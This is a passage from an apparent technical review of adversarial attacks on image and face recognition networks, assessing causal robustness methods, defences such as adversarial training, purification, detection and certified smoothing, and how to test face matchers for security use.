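Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, use random noise as the instrument. They start from the information bottleneck, a training method that makes a network keep as little information about the picture as it can while still predicting the label. If Z is the network's internal summary of the picture, training maximises

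I(Z; label) − α · I(Z; picture)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another and α sets the strength of the compression. The hope is that the network will discard details that an attacker could use.

The causal step adds noise of known size r to the network's internal features and measures how much the output changes per unit of noise:

effect = (output with noise − output without noise) / r

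Style does not affect the noise, so Hua and colleagues reason that this ratio measures the effect of the content alone. They compute the ratio for several draws of noise and penalise the network when the results differ.

The noise meets the conditions for an instrument, but it shows how the network's internal features affect the network's own output, which is not what matters for premise 4. Those features may describe a face or a background. In effect, the penalty makes the output respond evenly to random noise, and this smoothness can make a network harder to attack whether or not it uses spurious features.

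Hua and colleagues tested the method on AlexNet, an early convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, under a 20-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels, accuracy was 0.1% without a defence, 22.8% with the plain bottleneck and 35.9% with the causal step. Adversarial training reached 61.2% but was less accurate on unaltered pictures (85.4% against 91.8%). On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 50 grey levels, accuracy was 16.9% with the causal penalty alone, 39.0% with the bottleneck alone and 53.7% with both.

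Some of the measured robustness may be illusory. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that bottleneck networks obfuscate their gradients. The attacker's gradient then gives no useful direction, so the attack fails even though successful perturbations exist. Hua and colleagues ran several checks for this, such as confirming that an iterated attack did more damage than a single step, but passing such checks does not rule out the problem. AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks that includes one that does not use gradients, reduced accuracy from 35.9% to 28.7%.

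They also report 35.4% accuracy under an attack they call adaptive. An adaptive attack would specifically target the noise or the new penalty, but they used a 20-step version of Carlini and Wagner's attack and describe no change that would adapt it to the defence.

### Estimating causal features from attacked pictures

Kim and colleagues apply an instrumental variable to an adversarially trained network. Their instrument is the difference between the network's internal features for an attacked picture and for the original. They then train two small networks against each other. One learns to turn the difference into features that lead to the correct label, and the other learns to produce variations that make this as hard as possible. Kim and colleagues call the successful features causal.

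A deployed system could not use these features directly, because calculating them requires the original picture as well as the attacked one. Kim and colleagues therefore look for a small change to the original picture that makes the network produce nearly the same features. They then train a new network with an added penalty that pushes its response to attacked pictures towards the one the causal features would produce.

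Their evidence that the instrument is valid is doubtful. An instrument must be connected with the outcome only through the treatment. To check this, they fed the difference alone into the rest of the network, which then labelled 0.0% of the pictures correctly. But CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so predictions unrelated to the label would be right about 10% of the time. An accuracy of 0.0% suggests that the difference carries information about the correct label, because the predictions consistently exclude it. This is expected because the attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues' causal graph shows this influence as an arrow from the label to the perturbation. The estimated features may still be useful for training, but they are probably not free of confounding.

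Kim and colleagues added the penalty to five forms of adversarial training, on three network designs. It improved accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in all 15 cases, by 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points, with a median gain of one point. The largest gains came with the simplest form of adversarial training, and the other four gained at most 1.3 points. The method also helped on images of house numbers and on a larger collection of small photographs.

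Their main comparison uses six standard attacks. The lack of attacks tailored to the method matters less here than it would for a method that adds noise or a detector, because the extra penalty is used only during training and the resulting network is an ordinary one. A white-box attack on that network already follows the gradient of everything that produces the decision.

### How much the causal steps added

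All three training methods have been tested on CIFAR-10 with the same network design, a large WideResNet, under AutoAttack with a budget of 8 grey levels. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, balances accuracy on ordinary pictures against stability under attack.

| Causal method | Added to | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv | Adversarial training | 49.6% | 51.6% |
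| CausalAdv | TRADES | 52.5% | 54.1% |
| Instrumental-variable regression | Adversarial training | 45.6% | 49.5% |
| Instrumental-variable regression | TRADES | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Causal information bottleneck | Plain information bottleneck | 26.6% | 34.7% |

The two papers' figures for ordinary adversarial training, 49.6% and 45.6%, differ by about as much as the largest gain from adding a causal step, so other details of training can matter as much as that step. Even the best network in the table misclassified almost half the attacked pictures, which makes it far less robust than the four-premise argument implies.

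The gains are also weak evidence for the theory behind the methods, because each causal step changes the training in other ways too, for example by adding noise, a second task or an extra penalty. To attribute the gains to causal features, researchers would have to show that the network relied less on spurious features afterwards and that this change accounted for the gain. The main experiments measure accuracy under attack but not reliance on known spurious features, such as backgrounds.

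### Detecting an attack by removing parts of the network

*CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024), a different method from CausalAdv, is meant to detect attacked pictures while leaving the network as it is. It removes one filter at a time from the last convolutional layer and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Debbi calls a filter causal if removing it lowers that probability, so the word is used here only in the output sense.

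The resulting list of effects is a fingerprint of the decision. Debbi compares it with the fingerprint of a prototype, the picture that the network most confidently assigns to the predicted class. One test flags a picture as attacked if it has almost no causal filters. Another flags it if its fingerprint correlates poorly with the prototype's. A third test counts the filters that have no effect, and a fourth checks whether the most influential filters are the same as the prototype's.

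In a test on 6,000 ImageNet photographs, with pixel changes limited to 8 grey levels, CausAdv detected every picture altered by the basic iterative method and 83% to 86% of those altered by projected gradient descent, a closely related attack. Debbi reports a detection rate of 32% to 34% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but the raw counts in the paper give about 66% to 68%. The reported figure may therefore be the share of altered pictures that the test missed.

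False alarms are a more serious problem. Only 4,211 of 6,000 unaltered pictures passed the correlation test, so it would wrongly flag about 30% of such pictures. Comparing influential filters would wrongly flag more than 70%. The FIDO Alliance's strictest level for device logins requires that fewer than 5% of genuine users be rejected, so neither test would be usable on its own at a login.

Debbi reports no adaptive attack, which is a larger omission for a detector than for a training method. An attacker who knows about the fingerprint can add a second goal of keeping it close to the prototype's. This may not be hard, since projected gradient descent already produced fingerprints similar to the prototypes' in many cases without this goal.

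### When spurious features protect a network

Moayeri and colleagues found evidence against the argument in networks that really were more robust. They compared ordinary ImageNet networks with 20 adversarially trained ones, which covered two network sizes, two norms and five budgets for each norm.

One test used pictures in which other researchers had pasted objects onto new backgrounds. Some backgrounds came from pictures of the same class and others from random classes. A network that ignores backgrounds should do equally well on both. Nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks lost more accuracy on random backgrounds than the ordinary networks did, and so did five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. One of the ℓ2 networks lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary network of the same design.

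A second test used pictures of land birds and water birds, 95% of which had a matching background in the training set. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer. When the background did not match the bird, all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks.

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate in general, which could have caused part of the difference. To check this, the researchers tested both kinds of network on two other image collections. One contained blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded pictures with the usual backgrounds, and the other contained household objects photographed in people's homes from unusual angles. Relative to their accuracy on ordinary pictures, the adversarially trained networks did worse than standard ones only on the household objects. The loss therefore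 seems to occur when objects no longer appear with their usual backgrounds and viewpoints.

Moayeri and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse by adding a spurious feature and measuring robustness. They slightly raised the red values of most CIFAR-10 pictures in five classes and the green values of most pictures in the other five, and gave the remaining pictures the opposite tint. The more reliably the tint indicated the group of classes, the more accurate the network was under attack. Moving from the weakest to the strongest correlation changed accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it changed accuracy on unaltered pictures. This is probably because the tint covers the whole picture and helps the network rule out half the classes, so an attacker has to overcome it as well as the visible features of the object.

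These results contradict premise 2 as a general explanation. If attacks succeeded because networks rely on spurious features, a more robust network should rely on them less, and adding a spurious feature should not help. The background results also weaken premise 4. CausalAdv and the method of Kim and colleagues both build on adversarial training, which can make a network rely more on backgrounds, so the causal step may have to reverse an effect of that training.

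Moayeri and colleagues note that backgrounds and tints may differ from the faint spurious features that earlier researchers blamed for attacks. Defenders of the argument could therefore limit premise 2 to faint features. But then faintness would explain the attacks, and developers should remove faint features whether or not they come from the face. They would have no reason to remove a heavy fringe to protect a network from small pixel changes.

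Even if the internal features of robust networks are closer to human intuition, this would not show that the features are causal. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, report studies that suggest they are closer, though they treat this as unconfirmed. But a feature can make sense to people and still be spurious, as when a network uses a beach to identify a bird.

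The tint experiment was artificial, and the tint stayed in the test pictures. A person in front of a camera could remove a similar cue, for instance by taking off their glasses. The same spurious feature can therefore protect a face network from one attacker and expose it to another. It may have given such protection in the 2016 study, where the standard printed frames failed to hide one wearer whom the network seemed to associate with glasses.

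### Causal methods for detecting false faces

The closest tests on faces involve programs that decide whether a face is genuine rather than whose it is. In *Face Presentation Attack Detection by Excavating Causal Clues and Adapting Embedding Statistics*, Fang and Damer (2023) studied attacks that use printed photographs and replayed videos. Detectors of these attacks often learn the peculiarities of one camera or room and fail elsewhere. Fang and Damer treat the camera as a spurious factor and look for signs of forgery that persist when it changes.

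Their method has two parts, both used only during training. The first mixes the average and spread of internal features between two genuine faces, or between two false ones. This imitates new cameras and lighting without blurring the difference between genuine and false faces. The second randomly zeroes, shuffles or replaces about 20% of the 512 internal numbers. The network is then trained so that the difference between its original and altered predictions points to the correct answer.

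Fang and Damer trained on three of four datasets and tested on the remaining one, in all four combinations. The average of the error rates for missed attacks and rejected genuine faces fell from 17.4% to 11.6%. It was 14.1% with only the mixing and 13.5% with only the random changes. On a much larger and more varied collection, the error rate fell from 27.1% to 23.5%. These gains are useful, but some earlier methods did better on the four combinations, with error rates as low as 9.1%. The random changes do not target any known cause, and Fang and Damer acknowledge that true counterfactual features are impractical to generate.

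Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Orthogonal Subspace Intervention for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection*, tried to detect faces that software had swapped or altered. They started with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures. In each of five datasets, 32 directions accounted for more than 75% of the variation in CLIP's 1,024 internal features. The researchers believe that these directions mainly describe identity and background, which do not indicate forgery.

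Their method learns 32 directions in each of the network's last 12 layers and subtracts whatever lies along them:

remaining features = X − XQQᵀ

where X holds the original features and the columns of Q are the learned directions. If the method removed useful signs of forgery, the training error would rise, so training should steer Q towards irrelevant information. A classifier that could see only the removed part did little better than chance on some datasets, which supports this. On others it did clearly better, so the separation was incomplete.

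The researchers measured performance by the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen forged face a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would give 0.5. On five datasets they had not trained on, the detector averaged 0.902, compared with 0.896 for the best earlier method with results on all five. On one of these datasets, it reached 0.901, compared with 0.763 for the original CLIP features.

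Identity is the spurious feature in this method, but a matcher needs identity and should ignore signs of the camera or the software. A detector and a matcher therefore need different causal features, even for the same picture.

### Why new datasets are not attackers

Both studies show that a causal method can help a detector with unfamiliar cameras, people and forgeries, but neither shows that it would help against an attacker who computes a perturbation against the detector. Wang and colleagues tested robustness to blur, noise, compression and changes in colour, none of which were computed to fool their network. Fang and Damer's main experiments measure only performance on other datasets.

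The error rate on a new dataset is an average over the variation its collectors happened to record, whereas an attacker searches for the single most damaging change. Random noise has far less effect than an aligned change of the same size, so a detector could tolerate a lot of noise and still fail against a much smaller computed change.

Fang and Damer's theory contains this distinction. They start by trying to minimise the error under the worst possible intervention. Because that problem is hard to solve, they approximate it by making the training data and the interventions more varied. This is reasonable preparation for a new camera, but a few random changes are unlikely to include the one an attacker would choose.

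None of these papers tests a causal method on face matching, so they don't show whether one would protect a matcher against any attack, adaptive or not. Some of the methods would also need redesigning first. CausalAdv finds style in the directions that the final classifier does not use, and with ten classes, most directions are unused. ArcFace's final training layer has far more people than dimensions, so it would normally use every direction and leave none for style. Debbi's detector needs a prototype for each class, but a face recognition system has to handle people who were not in its training data. The enrolment photograph could serve as the prototype if the fingerprint of a genuine match stays stable when glasses, pose or lighting change.

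## Defences and what they withstand

Researchers have not tested the causal training methods against attacks on actual face matchers, but they have tested several other defences this way. Some of these change how the network learns, some alter or screen pictures before the network receives them, and some guarantee that no change below a certain size can succeed. Defences from 2024 to 2026 reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures much less than those from 2020. But strong adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, still succeed about half the time or more against the ones that researchers have tested with them.

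### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the network learns from attacked pictures with correct labels. Yang and colleagues write the method for face recognition as a min-max problem:

min over ω, W of the average over i of [ max over ‖ηᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f(xᵢ + ηᵢ), yᵢ, W ) ]

Here f is the part of the network that produces embeddings, with parameters ω. W is the final layer, with one direction for each person in the training data. ηᵢ is the perturbation to photograph xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct person, and L is the training loss. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation then adjusts the network to identify the correct person despite the attack. Yang and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 8 grey levels and nine attack steps of one level each. Because the attack starts again for every batch of photographs, nine steps make training take roughly ten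 times as much computation.

Their results for defended networks are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the median smallest change, in grey levels, that allowed dodging to succeed. The last column uses Carlini and Wagner's method and the scaled ℓ2 norm.

| Defence | Accuracy on LFW | ℓ∞, one step | ℓ∞, iterated | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (15 networks) | 98.2–99.7% | 1.31–2.64 | 1.06–1.78 | 0.54–0.85 |
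| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 4.19 | 2.77 | 0.75 |
| Fewer grey levels | 99.6% | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.78 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 8.00 | 4.56 | 1.86 |
| Adversarial training | 91.3% | 12.94 | 10.34 | 2.06 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 91.0% | 12.69 | 10.59 | 2.38 |
| Adversarial training with ArcFace's loss | 87.7% | 11.62 | 9.89 | 1.86 |

Adversarial training raised the median ℓ∞ change to about 10 grey levels, nearly six times the figure for the best undefended network. But the defended network misjudged about one ordinary pair in 11, whereas most undefended ones misjudged fewer than one in 100. A login system needs a stricter threshold than this test used, so the defended network would probably reject even more genuine users there. Adding a margin loss, such as the one in ArcFace, lowered accuracy further, to between 85.0% and 88.9%, and did not improve resistance to dodging.

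If the feature account of adversarial examples is right, the loss of accuracy is unsurprising, because the network has to give up faint patterns that help it tell people apart. The protection also depends on the type of change used in the training attack. Under the ℓ2 norm, the median rose to only two to three times the best undefended figure. Kilany and Mahfouz likewise note that a network trained on certain attacks remains vulnerable to others.

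Like other defences that act only during training, this one does not stop a white-box attacker from following the defended network's gradient, as Yang and colleagues did. A stronger attack could take more steps or use a type of change that the network was not trained on.

### Training on edited faces

Shapira and colleagues designed their training method, StyleAT, to defend against visible edits such as a change of age or pose. They take a network that already recognises faces and continue training it on ordinary pictures, edited pictures, and edited pictures with an added pixel perturbation of up to 24 grey levels. The network is trained to place each picture closer to another photograph of the same person than to the most similar photograph of anybody else in the batch. A full attack takes 30 steps, which would make training too slow, so they use a three-step version.

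The table shows the share of same-person pairs that a ResNet still matched when the attacker had full access to the network and its defence. The researchers left the DiffPrivate attack out of training.

| Attack | LFW, undefended | LFW, StyleAT | VGG-Face, undefended | VGG-Face, StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate edits | 70.8% | 84.3% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
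| Largest edits | 39.5% | 50.7% | 34.6% | 35.3% |
| DiffPrivate, largest edits | 33.8% | 47.2% | 17.4% | 18.1% |

StyleAT clearly helped on LFW but barely helped against the largest edits on VGG-Face. The moderate edits are the fairer test, because the largest edits also made people much worse at matching the faces.

The method appears to avoid the loss of accuracy that Yang and colleagues found, but the two measurements are not comparable. Shapira and colleagues set a lenient threshold, at which one stranger in 100 passes, and tested 216 pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face. The rise from 99.1% to 99.5% is a difference of one pair. A loss of accuracy that appears only at strict thresholds would not show up in this test. Preparing the training pictures took about nine days on one graphics processor, and each network then took four days on eight processors.

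The study also shows that StyleAT helps much less when the attacker can use the defended network. Without a defence, a second network, RepVGG, still matched 38.0% of LFW pairs after DiffPrivate's largest edits. With StyleAT, it matched 88.9% when the attacker computed the edits on the undefended network, but only 50.0% when the attacker used the defended one. Testing only the first kind of attack would therefore make the gain look about four times as large.

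### Changing the picture before recognition

Compressing a picture, blurring it slightly or rounding its colours can erase a faint perturbation with almost no loss of accuracy, but the protection is often weaker than it looks. With JPEG compression in RobFR, the iterated attack needed a median ℓ2 change of 1.36 grey levels for dodging. Carlini and Wagner's method needed only 0.75, which is within the range for undefended networks, so the iterated attack had missed smaller changes that also worked.

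Random resizing and padding looked much stronger. The system rescales each picture by a random amount and places it at a random position in a larger frame. Accuracy stayed at 99.4%, and under the ℓ2 norm the defence came close to adversarial training. This is weak evidence, because Yang and colleagues used general-purpose attacks. Such an attack computes its gradient for one random size and position, but the system then draws another, so the perturbation reaches the network out of line. The network itself is as fragile as before. An adaptive attacker looks for a perturbation that works for most draws:

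minimise the average of D(t(x′), r) over random changes t

This is the formula for impersonation, and a dodger would maximise the same average. Researchers call the technique expectation over transformation. Sharif and colleagues did something similar when they computed one glasses pattern for many photographs of the wearer. Even without this technique, taking 20 steps instead of one cut the ℓ∞ change needed for dodging under the random defence from 8.00 to 4.56 grey levels. With adversarial training, it fell only from 12.94 to 10.34. The one-step search had overstated the strength of the random defence more, and a search designed for that defence would probably find even smaller changes.

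*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which the most resilient matcher combined FaceNet with a simple blur. Attacks still succeeded against it 30.8% of the time. The organisers credit the blur for the matcher's resistance to gradient attacks, but they had computed those attacks on an ArcFace model, and attacks transfer poorly from ArcFace to FaceNet even without a blur. No entry used FaceNet without the blur, so the results don't show whether the blur or the poor transfer explains the resistance. An adversarially trained entry came last, but its equal error rate was 39% even on unaltered pictures, so it had barely learned to match faces.

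### Purification with generative models

A purifier replaces the incoming picture with a similar one that should lack the perturbation. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffPure as the standard purifier for images. DiffPure adds random noise to mask the perturbation. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones, then removes the noise. The developer doesn't need to retrain the matcher.

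In *Iterative Window Mean Filter*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested DiffPure on face logins and proposed an alternative, IWMF-Diff. It first picks a random three-by-three-pixel window, replaces all nine values with their average, and repeats this 3,136 times in each colour channel of a 112 by 112 crop. Neighbouring changes of +8 and −8 grey levels then largely cancel out. IWMF-Diff then adds noise and restores the picture with a diffusion model. The researchers made 500 impersonation attempts with each attack on an InsightFace model, using a budget of about 8 grey levels. The table gives the share of genuine pictures the system rejected and the share of attacks it accepted.

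| Defence | Genuine pictures rejected | Standard attack | Attack averaged over random draws | Purpose-built adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28% | 100% | 100% | – |
| PIN (an older purifier) | 17.6% | 16.4% | 20.4% | 87.6% |
| DiffPure | 5.0% | 5.0% | 17.6% | 99.4% |
| Filter alone | 6.4% | 6.2% | 7.6% | 80.4% |
| IWMF-Diff | 3.2% | 3.2% | 5.0% | 77.4% |

At each step, the purpose-built attack runs the current picture through the purifier, computes how the purified picture should change, and applies that change to the unpurified one. It defeated DiffPure almost every time, although DiffPure had stopped more than 80% of the averaged attacks. A defence can therefore withstand one adaptive attack but not another. IWMF-Diff did better, partly because of its randomness. The attack's success rate against it rose from 77.4% to 92.0% when Wang and colleagues switched the randomness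 off. Their attack used only one random draw per step, so an attack that averaged several draws might succeed more than 77.4% of the time.

Much of DiffPure's success against the standard attack also came from a stricter threshold. Wang and colleagues set each system's threshold so that the first two error rates in the table were equal. At the undefended system's threshold, DiffPure accepted 69.4% of standard attacks instead of 5.0%. It accepted 94.8% of attacks that transferred from another network, compared with 95.0% for no defence. IWMF-Diff accepted 8.6% of standard attacks and 44.3% of transferred ones.

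With this protection, genuine users are rejected more often and wait longer. DiffPure's rejection rate of 5.0% would narrowly fail the FIDO Alliance's strictest limit for device logins, and both diffusion methods took three to four seconds per picture. Doubling the attacker's budget to about 15 grey levels raised one standard attack's success rate from 17.4% to 92.8% against DiffPure, and from 6.6% to 37.2% against IWMF-Diff.

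Purification works poorly against visible edits that already look natural. Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPure raised the share of correct matches under DiffPrivate by up to 36.6 percentage points but lowered it by up to 6 points under their own attack. A face that looks ten years older is still a plausible photograph, so a diffusion model is unlikely to make it younger.

### Detecting altered pictures

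A detector tries to reject altered pictures before they reach the matcher, which stays unchanged. Tremoço and colleagues ran a competition with a separate track for detectors. Entrants could train on ten kinds of attack, and the organisers tested the detectors on four, three of which were new. The winning detector was a small network that was trained to identify each of the ten attacks and then added up their scores. It missed 0.2% of altered pictures and flagged 3.5% of clean ones. Another entry flagged only 0.4% of clean pictures but missed 8.7% of altered ones, mainly because it often missed a grid of black lines drawn over the face.

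False alarms matter because attacks are rare. If one login in 10,000 is an attack, the winning detector would flag about 350 genuine users for every attack it caught. A system could purify the flagged pictures instead of rejecting them, which Kilany and Mahfouz describe as a way to avoid distorting genuine pictures unnecessarily.

The organisers did not adapt their attacks to the entries. As with Debbi's fingerprints, an attacker who knew the detector could add a second goal, here a low detector score S:

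minimise D(x′, r) + c · S(x′)

where S is high for pictures that look altered and c sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. Shapira and colleagues point to earlier work in which white-box attackers evaded detectors of synthetic images. They add that rejecting every edited picture would also turn away people who use beauty filters.

### Training on patches

Training on faint perturbations doesn't prepare a network for printed glasses, which change a small area strongly. Defence against occlusion attacks (DOA) applies adversarial training to patches instead. During training, a program chooses where to place a patch on the face and fills it with a computed pattern, and the network learns to recognise the person despite the patch.

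In Shapira and colleagues' tests, DOA lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, but it did not reliably protect against other kinds of change. On LFW, it raised the share of pairs that a ResNet matched under DiffPrivate's largest edits from 33.8% to 42.6%, but lowered the share under the researchers' own largest edits from 39.5% to 35.4%. Cohen and Sharif tested their infrared glasses against a patch-trained network, and impersonation still succeeded in 37% of pictures, nearly all of which showed the same wearer.

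Some methods try to find an adversarial patch and remove it. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes DIFFender, in which a diffusion model guided by text prompts locates the patch and repaints the area. The survey also covers RADAP, which trains both the matcher and a patch finder on faces with parts masked out, so that the matcher depends less on any one region.

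Removing a patch from the image should work better against impersonation than against dodging. Without the computed pattern, nothing moves the embedding towards the target. But the wearer's forehead or eyes are still missing from the image, and a generator that fills in the gap can only estimate what was there. The patch still hides part of the face, as an ordinary disguise would, and that may be enough for dodging. An adaptive attacker would also choose a pattern or shape that the patch detector fails to detect.

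### Certified robustness

All the results above depend on the attacks that researchers tried, and a better attack could lower them. A certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the decision for a particular picture, so it holds against every attack within that limit.

The most general method is randomised smoothing, which according to *SPLITZ* (2024) works with any classifier. The system makes many copies of the picture and adds fresh random noise to each. The noise for every pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The system classifies all the copies and returns the most frequent answer. If p_A is the probability of that answer and p_B the probability of the runner-up, the certified radius in the ℓ2 norm is

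R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Then

R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32

An attacker who changes the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The guarantee works because, if the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap, and the network must give the same answer to any picture in both. In the worst case, a change of 0.32 (1.28σ) lowers the probability of the top answer from 0.9 to 0.5, where another answer can tie with it.

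The radius of 0.32 equals about 82 grey levels for the whole picture, or only 0.42 levels per value when spread evenly over the 37,632 values of a 112 by 112 colour crop. For dodging attacks on undefended networks, Yang and colleagues measured medians of 0.54 to 0.85 in the same scaled norm. The certificate in this example therefore rules out only changes smaller than most attackers need even without a defence. With more confident probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the radius would grow to 0.77, or about one grey level per value.

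Physical objects are far outside this range. A pair of glasses that covers 5% of the crop changes about 1,882 values. If it changes each by half the pixel range, its size is

√(1,882 × 0.5²) ≈ 22

That is nearly 70 times the certified radius. To cover it at the same probabilities, σ would have to be about 17 times the full range from black to white, and noise that strong would hide the face completely.

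Even σ = 0.25 means noise of 64 grey levels, which makes faces harder to recognise, and the system has to process many noisy copies for each decision. The certificate can also understate the system's robustness. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses the gap between certified and measured robustness, and finds that a certificate becomes tighter when it accounts for how fast the network's output changes near the given picture.

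### Certificates for embeddings

A face matcher has no fixed classes to vote on, so the formula does not apply to it directly. *RetrievalGuard* (2022), which covers similar-image search, averages the embeddings of the noisy copies instead of taking a vote. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) does the same for embeddings of length one, which its system compares with a prototype for each class. A face login compares an embedding with an enrolled one in much the same way.

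Averaging limits how fast the embedding can move. If every embedding has length one, a change of size s in the picture moves the average by at most

s · √(2/π) / σ

With σ = 0.25, a change of size s to the image moves the average embedding by at most 3.2s. At the threshold of RobFR's ArcFace model, a system accepts two embeddings if the Euclidean distance between them is less than 1.20. An impostor whose average embedding starts 1.41 from the target's has to move it by 0.22. The guarantee therefore covers changes up to 0.22/3.2, or about 0.07, which is less than a tenth of a grey level per pixel value when spread evenly over the image.

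Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, avoid random noise by building a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output never moves further than its input. They prove that this is enough to certify a face matcher that compares angles. The certified radius, the size of input change proven not to alter the match decision, is proportional to the length of the output vector before scaling, because the same movement turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. A movement of 0.32 can turn a vector of length 1 by up to 19 degrees, but one of length 10 by less than 2. The usual training methods gave very small certified radii, so Paik and colleagues propose a method that enlarges them. They describe their system as a proof of concept.

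Networks of this type have been difficult to scale up. *LipNeXt* reports scaling image classifiers to as many as billions of parameters, with record results on datasets of small images. However, a classifier's certificate does not carry over to the faces of people who were not in its training data without further work like that of Paik and colleagues.

Pérez and colleagues combine their search over glasses, pose, age, smile and gender with a certification technique, so the guarantee covers how far these attributes, rather than pixels, can vary. This is closer to the changes that occur in front of a camera. However, the guarantee applies only to faces that the image generator can produce, and an attacker can wear a pattern that the generator cannot produce.

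### Measures outside the matcher

An operator can also make attacks harder to deliver, whatever the network's weaknesses. Each measure stops particular attacks and leaves others untouched.

| Measure | Stops | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Depth sensing | Flat portraits on paper, screens or T-shirts | Shaped masks, or patterned glasses on a real face |
| Infrared sensing | Many screens and prints, which look unlike skin in infrared | Patterns computed for infrared |
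| Random challenge | Recorded video | Face swapping that responds in real time |
| Signed camera channel | Injected video | Anything that the real camera films |
| Second factor | Impersonation by someone who has only defeated the matcher | Dodging |
| Attempt limit | Attacks that need many tries or queries | Attacks computed in advance on a similar network |
| Human review | Visible objects and obvious mismatches | Dodging that raises no alert |

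Depth and infrared sensors help establish that a real face is present. That check would have stopped the printed T-shirts but not Cohen and Sharif's glasses, which were worn on real faces. Neither sensor helps if the attacker can replace its signal. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) lists three places where an attacker can inject a false picture: in the camera feed, inside the app or device, and between the app and the remote service. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics, a testing laboratory, said vendors disagree about which parts of this path they are responsible for.

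With a signed channel, the camera cryptographically signs each frame, and the remote service checks the signature. Software that imitates a camera lacks the secret key, and altering a signed frame invalidates its signature. The protection works only while the key stays secret, and it requires hardware that an ordinary webcam in a browser does not provide.

A random challenge requires a response that the attacker could not have recorded beforehand. In Reality Defender's test of Google's selfie check, requiring head movements did not stop the attack, because an employee made them live behind a synthetic face. Stephanie Schuckers of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte described a harder challenge at Biometric Update's conference. The screen shows shapes in a random order, and the software checks for their reflections in the user's eyes, so a synthetic face would have to reproduce each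 reflection in time.

A second factor, such as a passcode or a key stored on the user's phone, limits the damage when the matcher fails. Limiting attempts helps most against unreliable attacks. One wearer in the 2016 glasses study impersonated his target in 16% of photographs. If attempts were independent, each with that chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 41% in three attempts and 83% in ten. Limits also hinder attackers who learn from a service's answers, as Sharif and colleagues did on Face++. Returning only "match" or "no match" instead of a precise score gives them less to learn from. But an attacker who has a copy of the network can develop the attack without querying the service and may need only one attempt.

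A human reviewer can't see a change of two grey levels, but the altered photograph still looks like the attacker, so comparing it with the target's photograph may expose the impersonation. At a staffed gate, an officer can also ask a traveller to remove patterned glasses or a forehead patch. Officers using a police camera in a busy street can't do this, because they review only the faces that the system has matched.

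## Testing a system for security-sensitive use

Before an operator uses a face recognition system to secure a door, a border or an account, someone has to test how it behaves under attack, because the usual accuracy figures don't show this.

### Why accuracy benchmarks mislead

A false match rate of one in a million is measured on strangers who are not trying to fool the system. An attacker who deliberately searches for the network's errors can succeed far more often. Kim and colleagues' synthetic faces, for example, often passed at thresholds that strict.

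Even without a technical attack, the false match rate depends on who the impostors are. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial products that check identity online in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that false matches on the median product were 11 times as frequent when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner. Only seven of the 16 products kept the rate acceptable. One vendor, Shufti, reported an overall rate below one in 10,000, but a rate of one in 5,000 for similar people (50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons). A thief who can choose among stolen documents can get the higher rate by picking one whose owner is demographically similar.

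Accurate matching also doesn't show that the rest of the system is secure. The products in the DHS tests rejected 99.99% of impostors across more than 7.8 million attempts, according to Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*. But the median liveness check caught only 53% of presentations made with the most successful kind of false face.

### Attack success at a fixed threshold

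The simplest measure of resistance is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the decision the attacker wants. For a system that accepts a pair when the cosine is at least t, it is

impersonation: share of attacked pairs with cos θ ≥ t

dodging: share of attacked pairs with cos θ < t

Here θ is the angle between the attacked picture and the reference photograph.

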